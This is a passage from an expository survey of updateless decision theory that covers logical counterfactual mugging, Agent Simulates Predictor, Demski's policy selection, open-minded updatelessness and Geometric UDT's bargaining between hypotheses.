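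DiGiovanni argues that we should therefore choose a self-locating rule for reasons unrelated to betting. If Beauty picked the rule that led to the best decisions, her confidence that the coin landed heads would depend on whether she accepted EDT and how much she cared about her other wakings, neither of which has any bearing on how the coin lands. An updateless agent can accept this argument and still choose as before, since its choice doesn't depend on its self-locating beliefs.

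The agreement gives causal decision theorists who think they might be simulations a reason to one-box that they can accept. It also shows that an agent in the middle of a problem can see its updateless policy as the right thing to do, not merely as a commitment it regrets. But it doesn't independently support judging policies by the prior. Cooper and colleagues were looking for beliefs that would make CDT agree with that standard, so their success can't show that the standard is correct.

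It also doesn't vindicate causal reasoning over conditioning. Cooper and colleagues calculate a policy's value under the prior by conditioning on the policy, and they leave open whether a dependant is linked to the agent by causation or by mere correlation, so the smoking lesion could count as a dependant. With the earlier figures and one choice of weights, the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the smoker, who gains 1,000 by smoking, and 1/2 that it is the lesion, in which case "smoking" makes the disease 60 percentage points more likely, an expected loss of 60,000. The agent abstains, as an updateless EDT agent does, and a causal decision theorist would consider that wrong.

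## Which prior should the policy be judged by?

Cooper and colleagues test a causal agent's choices against the policy that is best according to the prior, and the arguments for UDT use the same standard. The exact prior often hardly matters. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, if the prior probability of heads is p, the policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, so an updateless agent should pay as long as p is above 1/101. But an updateless agent doesn't let later evidence correct its prior, so a bad prior can do lasting damage.

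It is also unclear what prior an agent with limited computing power should have. Its beliefs change both when it observes something and when it finishes a calculation. As Demski puts it in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that chooses its policy before thinking relies on very poor beliefs, but if it thinks for a long time first, it may learn exactly what it would have done better to ignore.

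### A coin that the agent could calculate

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces Omega's coin with a digit of π. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 if the digit were even. A mathematical fact used this way is called a logical coin.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 1/2 each, so paying is worth $4,950, as it was with an ordinary coin. Once the agent has done the calculation, "the digit is odd" is as plainly false as 2 + 2 = 5. It seems absurd to give up money because of what would have happened if the digit were odd.

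*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose a program that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor, which will face Omega with all the computing power it needs. The original program receives the winnings. If it can decide only whether the successor pays, its choice amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It should take that bet, so it writes a successor that pays even after proving that the digit is even.

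But the successor could also calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. Whether this is a good idea depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done. Suppose Omega just runs the agent's program. If the digit is odd, the program pays, so the agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. This policy is worth $5,000, slightly more than always paying.

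Nesov's Omega instead finds the point where the program uses the result of its calculation and replaces "odd" with "even". The altered program does not pay. The agent therefore still gets nothing when the digit is odd, so always paying is better.

Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a digit of π were different. Omega can handle an ordinary coin by running the program on the input "the coin landed tails", but with a calculation the answer depends on which part of the program Omega chooses to alter. Dai also suggested why an agent might pay. If its calculation returns "even", it can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered the program, so it should act as if it doesn't know. A causal agent that might be the predictor's simulation has a similar reason to take one box.

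An agent that pays Omega should still be willing to calculate in other problems. Suppose somebody offers it a straight bet on the digit, which wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Accepting without calculating is worth $4,950, but calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $5,000. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which records discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, credits Dai with a design that handles both cases, UDT 2, which chooses which program to run next instead of which answer to give. According to the agent's early beliefs, the best program for the straight bet is "calculate the digit, then accept if it is odd", while the best program for Nesov's mugging is "pay". Demski describes UDT 2 as a form of UDT 1.1 that also decides how long to think before it settles on a policy.

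The workshop notes propose a way to compare these programs. The agent gives weight to several theories, such as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "the digit is even" and Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "the digit is odd". One of these is inconsistent, but the contradiction may take a long time to find. The agent imagines drawing a proof at random from one of the theories, with short proofs more likely. The probability that running program B yields utility u is then the chance that the proof shows "if I run B, the utility is u", given that it shows some utility for B. This gives the agent conditional probabilities even for programs it won't run, which is what an evidential agent needs. But these probabilities depend on which proofs are short, and Troll Bridge is a counterexample to proposals of that kind.

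### When knowing more costs money

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem described by Gary Drescher, shows how extra computing power can hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. The agent can simulate the predictor in full and learn what she put in the large box. She can't simulate the agent, but she can reason about it well enough to foresee its choice. Once the agent knows the contents, it takes both boxes because that is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. An agent too weak to run the simulation could have taken one box and left with $1,000,000.

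*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs in different systems. One uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

Suppose the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length. The agent can show that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. It concludes that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

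Now suppose they swap systems, so that the predictor has the stronger axioms but a limited search. The agent can follow her search step by step, so it can prove what she put in the box. But it can't prove that her system is reliable, so it can't conclude that her prediction has to match its choice. If the box is full, it proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this, so she leaves the box empty.

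A commenter notes that one could defend the agent's choice, since it has no proof that the predictor's system is consistent. He still finds it worrying that the agent can prove one-boxing yields nothing but can't prove it yields $1,000,000. This is the five-and-ten problem again, because the agent's knowledge of the box makes the good option look worthless.

### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

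In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy before it has had time to learn too much. He uses a logical inductor, whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility by these early beliefs, conditional on choosing it. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
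3. Run the inductor for longer, give its later beliefs to the chosen program, and take the action the program returns.

Demski applies this to a series of ever-larger versions of each problem, in which the agent has more and more time for both stages. The agent sometimes explores by choosing a policy at random. It also has to add new policies to its list slowly, because otherwise its estimates for most of them would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would probably be one it had overrated.

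Through exploration, the agent eventually learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. With a logical coin, it learns to pay Omega, provided that the digit is too hard to calculate in the first stage. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent's early beliefs don't include what the predictor will do, but the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent will choose. The agent therefore takes one box and finds it full. In XOR blackmail, it learns to refuse to pay, because the chance of termites is the same whichever policy it chooses.

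All this depends on when the first stage ends. It has to end late enough for the agent's beliefs to be sensible but early enough that the agent hasn't learned what it should disregard. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it includes no rule for choosing that point. Stopping earlier lets the agent treat easier calculations as logical coins, but it also makes the agent take crazier possibilities seriously and learn more slowly.

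Sometimes there may be no such point. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. But if its first beliefs include facts about itself, it can infer that it exists and may see no reason to plant anything. Policy selection also fails at Troll Bridge, however short the first stage is, because that stage keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

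Demski argues that an observer can see how a problem's outcome depends on the agent by imagining different agents in it, but the agent can't, because it is already part of the problem. Proposals for better counterfactuals are attempts to give the agent the observer's view. Policy selection gives it something similar by going back to a time when it didn't know what it would do, and then conditioning in the ordinary way. On this view, an agent gets different counterfactuals by conditioning after different amounts of thought, and no single set is the correct one.

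Conditioning on a policy can magnify errors in early beliefs, which makes it more serious that logical induction guarantees so little about those beliefs. With a million policies, the average policy has a prior probability of one in a million. An error of that size in the probability of "I have this policy and the box is full" can change the probability of a full box, given the policy, from 0 to 1. An agent that intervenes avoids dividing by the probability of its policy, but it still needs a causal model, and one based on the same early beliefs might be no better.

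### Ignoring what the predictor ignores

Demski and colleagues use their version of counterfactual mugging with practice tosses to work out what a better prior should do. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and an agent whose policy is to pay loses $10 on heads and can earn $100 on tails.

In version A, Omega considers only the practice tosses that the agent saw, so the agent should pay only if those tosses make the probability of heads less than 10/11. In version B, the chance of getting the $100 equals the agent's overall chance of paying across all the practice tosses it might have seen, so it should pay whatever tosses it saw.

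Suppose the agent sees ten heads in ten practice tosses. The prior assigns probability 1/11 to ten heads and 1/12 to ten heads followed by another head. A policy of paying after ten heads costs an average of 10 × 1/12 = 83 cents in both versions. In version A, the policy gains only when ten heads are followed by tails, so its average gain is 100 × (1/11 − 1/12) = 76 cents, and the agent should refuse.

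In version B, the policy raises the agent's overall chance of paying by 1/11. The toss that counts lands tails half the time, so the gain is $100 × 1/2 × 1/11 ≈ $4.55. For any other set of practice tosses, the gain in version B is also at least five times the cost.

The agent should therefore ignore exactly the evidence that the predictor ignores. It needs no special rule for this, because the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior depends on the practice tosses in version A but not in version B. The same principle explains why the agent should use its calculation of the digit of π if Omega runs the agent's program with that calculation intact, but should choose as if it had never done the calculation if Omega replaces the result.

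### What does a calculation observe?

To apply this principle to its own thinking, an agent needs a prior over what it might later work out. Martín Soto and Demski tried to supply one in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023). They added rationality conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT for an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. But Demski and colleagues say that this version "is not a very good one", and that the work didn't lead to a theorem showing that such an agent would want to keep its way of choosing.

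One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes, since thinking may change thousands of its probabilities without it seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the whole list of its current probabilities as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list.

A logical inductor can't easily form expectations about these lists. At any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all its later probabilities would be far longer than any of those. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" addresses this problem by requiring the inductor's probabilities for such long statements to be consistent with one another in certain ways. One can then treat each change in its beliefs as an ordinary Bayesian update on an observation.

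The agent also has to estimate how well it would do given that it takes a certain action in a certain state of belief. These conditions are long statements, and what the agent knows about short ones may not carry over sensibly to them. Demski and colleagues suggest two requirements that might help: the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and, as Soto proposed, an agent that believes a general law should believe its instances, however long. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that requirements like these would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent with limited computing power.

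### A prior that the agent never outgrows

An agent that updates can recover from a poor prior as long as that prior gives the truth some probability, because evidence gradually outweighs the prior. An updateless agent keeps caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Critics object that it gives up value in the real world to benefit worlds that don't exist. The agent's builders already know a good deal about the real world, so they would rather it didn't make this sacrifice. These critics think an agent should keep updating at least until it knows as much as its builders, and only then commit to policies.

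Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. The prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so an updateless agent pays every week for the rest of its life. Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if a digit of π is used in place of the coin, even though a defender can say that this is just the original mugging with larger sums.

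The problem is more serious if the agent's prior includes many strange worlds, as it must for the agent to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. In one such world, lizards might give $10 billion to any agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. If the prior probability of that world is one in a million, it adds $10,000 to the expected value of refusing, while paying has an expected value of about $4,950. The agent therefore refuses Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth. This is like the No-mega case, except that a tiny probability is enough if the reward is large.

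Defenders reply that any Bayesian can have a bad prior. An agent that updates might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it for this after death. That is true, but an agent that updates would at least stop caring about the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth. Worlds that punish refusing might cancel out the worlds that reward it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, and in a broad prior even a small imbalance could outweigh what the agent knows about its own situation.

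### When both sides commit early

Choosing early helps an updateless agent against an opponent who responds to what it does. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* retells a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. A person who knows that her opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn nothing. She gets $9, despite being the worse predictor, because her opponent has to accept her choice.

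If both players reason like this person, both write 9 and get nothing. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that updateless agents are prone to this. Each wants to settle its policy first so that the other has to adapt, which means deciding quickly and on little information. But choosing a policy that covers everything the other agent might do is harder than choosing a single act, and the agents have less time to do it.

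An updateless agent can adopt the policy of waiting and responding to what it learns, but it has to judge from its early beliefs when that is wise. Because it chooses by its prior, it can't rely on experience to learn how others tend to behave as ordinary players do, and two such agents have no reason to share a prior. Demski compares them to people who each step behind a veil of ignorance to agree on fair rules, but can't tell whether they have stepped behind the same veil.

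Evidential reasoning could solve this problem if each agent's prior contains the right correlation between their choices. An agent that considers writing 9 should then expect a sufficiently similar agent to write 9 too, and should treat writing 5 as evidence that both will write 5. But agents that start with different priors may disagree about how similar they are. Demski had hoped that this kind of reasoning would let updateless agents cooperate in general, but concluded that it wouldn't without some new idea. He still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, but no longer thought so about mathematical ones. He was uneasy about treating the two differently because he doubted that there is a sharp line between them.

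### Revising the prior

One reply to these objections is that an agent can revise its prior without updating on everything it sees. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who signs as SMK call this open-minded updatelessness. The agent changes its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, or when it improves its view of how to set a prior. It then follows the best policy according to the revised prior.

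Suppose an agent has never thought of anything like Omega. When Omega asks for $100 and explains the game, the agent adds the game to its prior and gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. It doesn't then update on the coin having landed tails, so it pays. If it also realises that No-mega is just as likely, it revises its prior again and keeps its money.

It is hard to separate learning about a possibility from learning which possibility is real. When the agent proves that a digit of π is even, it isn't obvious which kind of learning this is. Revising the prior can also leave the agent worse off. An agent that expects to revise its prior may want to commit to a policy first, just as one that expects to update may. There might even be predictors who reward agents for never revising, so there is no general rule for which revisions are safe.

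An evidential agent can't learn how a new possibility is related to its policy by conditioning its old prior, because that prior gave the possibility no probability. In this example, when the agent adds Omega to its prior, it has to decide that Omega's prediction will match its policy. If it gets that correlation wrong, its conditional expectations will be wrong too.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

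Demski's *Geometric UDT* offers a more definite method. His example is an AI system whose builders know that people value either puppies or rainbows, but not which. Each is equally likely, and the system will find out which soon after it is turned on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

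The best policy depends on whether people care only about their own world or also about what the system would have done in the other one. The table shows each policy's expected value if they care about both worlds equally and if they care only about their own.

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
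| Make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If people care about both worlds, an updateless system always makes rainbows, even when it has learned that people value puppies. To fix this, Demski treats the two hypotheses as bargaining parties and applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way for two parties to divide the gains from working together. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, each party works out what it could get alone and rejects any deal that would leave it with less.

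In Geometric UDT, the fallback is the policy π₀ that an agent would follow if it updated. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses H, of

E[u | π, H] − E[u | π₀, H].

It has to exclude policies that lower the value under any hypothesis below the fallback, partly because the product of two losses is positive and would be counted as a gain. Always making rainbows would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so the agent rejects that policy. The agent can't improve on the fallback here, because anything that raises the value under one hypothesis lowers it under the other. If puppies were easier to make in the world where people value rainbows, and rainbows were easier to make in the world where people value puppies, a trade could raise the value under both hypotheses.

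The chosen policy still maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which expresses what the agent believes. In the example, the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. At that probability, always making puppies, always making rainbows and making what people value all have the same expected utility.

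One reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the system should make rainbows everywhere because they are easier to make. Demski agreed for the case where the 50% expresses what people want. If it expresses their uncertainty about what they truly want, he thinks they should prefer a policy that is good by their true values, whatever those are. But Geometric UDT guarantees only that its policy does at least as well as the fallback under each hypothesis. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, while the fallback is worth only 100.

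The method also fails when policies rank in exactly the opposite order under two hypotheses. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product is always zero, and the agent is indifferent even to changes that would be better under all the other hypotheses. Demski notes that a very broad set of hypotheses may contain an opposite for each one, which would make bargaining impossible.

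The result of bargaining can depend on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in Nesov's mugging, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off than the fallback under tails, so it refuses. If both belong to a single hypothesis, "Omega exists and tossed a fair coin", paying gains $4,950 in expectation, so the agent pays. Bargaining also doesn't change the conditional expectations within each hypothesis. If a hypothesis gives a policy almost no probability, its conditional expectation for that policy may be badly wrong, and the agent will then bargain over gains that don't exist.
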